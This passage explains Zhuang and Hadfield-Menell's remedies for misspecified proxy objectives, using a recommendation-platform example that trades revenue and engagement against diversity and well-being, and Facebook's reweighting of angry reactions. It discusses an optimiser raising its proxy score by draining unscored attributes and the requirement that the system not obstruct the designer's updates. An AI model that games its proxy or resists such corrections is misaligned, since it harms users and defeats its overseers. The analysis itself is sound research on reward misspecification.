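One remedy is to hold every unscored attribute fixed. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy gives the scored attributes the same value as the designer does. But here the platform gains nothing, because the four attributes already use all the resources, so revenue and engagement can rise only if something else falls. If all four instead start at 2, holding the unscored attributes fixed raises total utility from 8 to 17.6, compared with 14.1 without the restriction and a maximum possible of 20.

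The designer can instead update the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes for which a small increase would raise utility most. Utility is then certain to rise if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates. If the proxy can include only two attributes, this guarantee ends when a small increase in any of the top three would raise utility equally, because the system might then take resources from the third to improve the other two.

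Combining the two remedies removes this obstacle. In each round, the designer scores only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value and holds the others fixed. On the platform, the first round could trade well-being for revenue until both reach 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. A second round does the same with diversity and engagement, which raises the total to 20. Under the paper's assumptions, including diminishing returns, this process always converges to the best possible state.

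These conditions are hard to meet because the designer has to know the marginal value of every attribute. Each round on the platform also needs a score for diversity or well-being, which the designers left out because these qualities were so hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and that the system must not obstruct the updates.

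Reviews must also be frequent enough to keep up with change. After Facebook linked angry reactions to misinformation, it took about ten months to announce that it would give those reactions a weight of zero.
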